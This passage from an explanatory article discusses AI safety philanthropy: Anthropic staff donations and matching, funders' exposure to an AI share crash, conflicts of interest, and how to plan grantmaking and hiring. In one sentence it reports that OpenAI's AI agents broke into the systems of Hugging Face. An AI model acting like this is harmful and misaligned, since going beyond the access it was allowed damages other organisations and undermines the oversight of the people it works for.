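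Chen also asked how exposed other funders were, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz had much of their wealth in AI. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. A crash could therefore shrink the new gifts and several of the field's existing budgets at once. Todd thought that selling AI shares would help a little, but that other investments would probably fall too.

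Another of Chen's respondents suggested this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be far less useful if AI had stalled. That is true of some crashes, but Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a rival overtook it, or because the government shut it down in favour of another company, a possibility Chen raised. AI would then be as dangerous as before, with less money for work on the risks.

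### Will the money favour Anthropic's view of safety?

The same reliance on Anthropic's success creates a conflict of interest. A reader of Kim's article feared that the gifts would pay for technical researchers who work in or alongside AI companies and reassure the public, while people campaigning to stop the development of superhuman AI got nothing. People who think Anthropic is as reckless as its competitors would lose influence. Kim replied that the money probably would go overwhelmingly to technical work, but that alignment research was still worth doing. Kim proposed that other donors pay for political advocacy, which was already short of money.

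Part of the bias may come from the rules rather than donors' opinions. Donor-advised funds normally give only to charities. If Anthropic's match also covers only charitable gifts, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million of stock to a research charity provides it with $4 million. A lobbying group that doesn't qualify would get only $1 million, so each dollar it received would have to do four times as much good to match the gift to research, even before counting tax benefits. Many employees who favoured lobbying would therefore still give to research.

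Anthropic itself has funded advocacy, giving Public First Action $40 million in 2026. This is good evidence that the company's money can reach political work, but little evidence that its staff will fund groups that want to shut it down. Supporting regulation can even be in a shareholder's interest. Parekh (2026) reports in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic* that Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November, the day its chief executive called for more regulation of advanced AI. A rumour that AI had broken a widely used encryption method was also spreading that morning, so the cause of the jump is unclear.

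Existing funders have the same problem. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a non-profit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. If the non-profit pays for AI safety, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case also counts in the donors' favour, because philanthropy had paid for a group able to do the work, although it was OpenAI's choice to invite that group.

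*We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* is harsher, arguing that safety researchers and funders have collaborated with AI companies and that the field lacks the training and mindset for confrontational tactics such as civil disobedience. It recommends funding a movement outside AI safety that would be ready to act when a crash came. Its author was already helping organisers plan such a movement. Few donors whose gifts consist of AI shares are likely to pay for this, so whether any do is a fair test of how independent the new funding is of AI companies.

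### If half the money comes, or none

Training more grantmakers would make sense even if the gifts fell far short of expectations. In the example of $380 million a year, funders would need about 15 more grantmakers, at the 2026 average of roughly $26 million each. Half that amount would require seven or eight, which is fewer than funders wanted to add before any of these gifts arrived. If AI shares crashed and no gifts came, existing funders would probably have less money too, and some of the new grantmakers would have little to do. Most could return to research or policy after losing a year or two.

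Shared databases are cheap and would be useful with any budget, since donors with little money need to choose more carefully. Advice for new donors is riskier. Suppose an advisory team costs $1.5 million a year and makes $50 million of gifts 10 per cent more effective, an improvement worth $5 million. If the gifts total only $25 million, the improvement is worth $2.5 million, which still covers the cost. If there are no gifts, the $1.5 million is wasted, but that is a small loss for a field of this size.

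Hiring in advance is much riskier. A research group that takes on 40 people at $250,000 each adds $10 million a year to its costs. If the gifts don't come, it must dismiss them or compete for the remaining money, as many groups did in 2023. Training programmes carry the same risk, because someone who starts a fellowship in early 2027 will be looking for a job before anyone knows what the founders will give. Programmes can safely expand with money they already hold, provided they set some aside for their graduates' first jobs.

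The charity GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is a useful model. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive the money, so it spent part of 2026 arranging a supply of phones at about $15 each. A shortage of phones would limit how much it could give if donations surged, but the phones are useful at its present size too. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably training more managers, whom organisations already lack.

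Donors could do the most to protect the people they fund. 80,000 Hours expects that much of the new money might take years to give away, and any unsold shares would be exposed to the market until then. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, a donation adviser complains that people hold AI wealth at enormous risk and then give it away very cautiously. An employee could instead sell when the lock-up ends, keep the proceeds in safer investments inside a donor-advised fund, and take more risks with the grants. Kim feared money sitting in a fund like this, but it could pay researchers' salaries for several years after a crash.

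The main argument against selling, as Todd pointed out, is that if AI transforms the economy, AI shares could do perhaps ten times as well as the market at a time when safety work may most need money. This is a reason to keep some shares for grants in the 2030s, but not to rely on them for next year's salaries.
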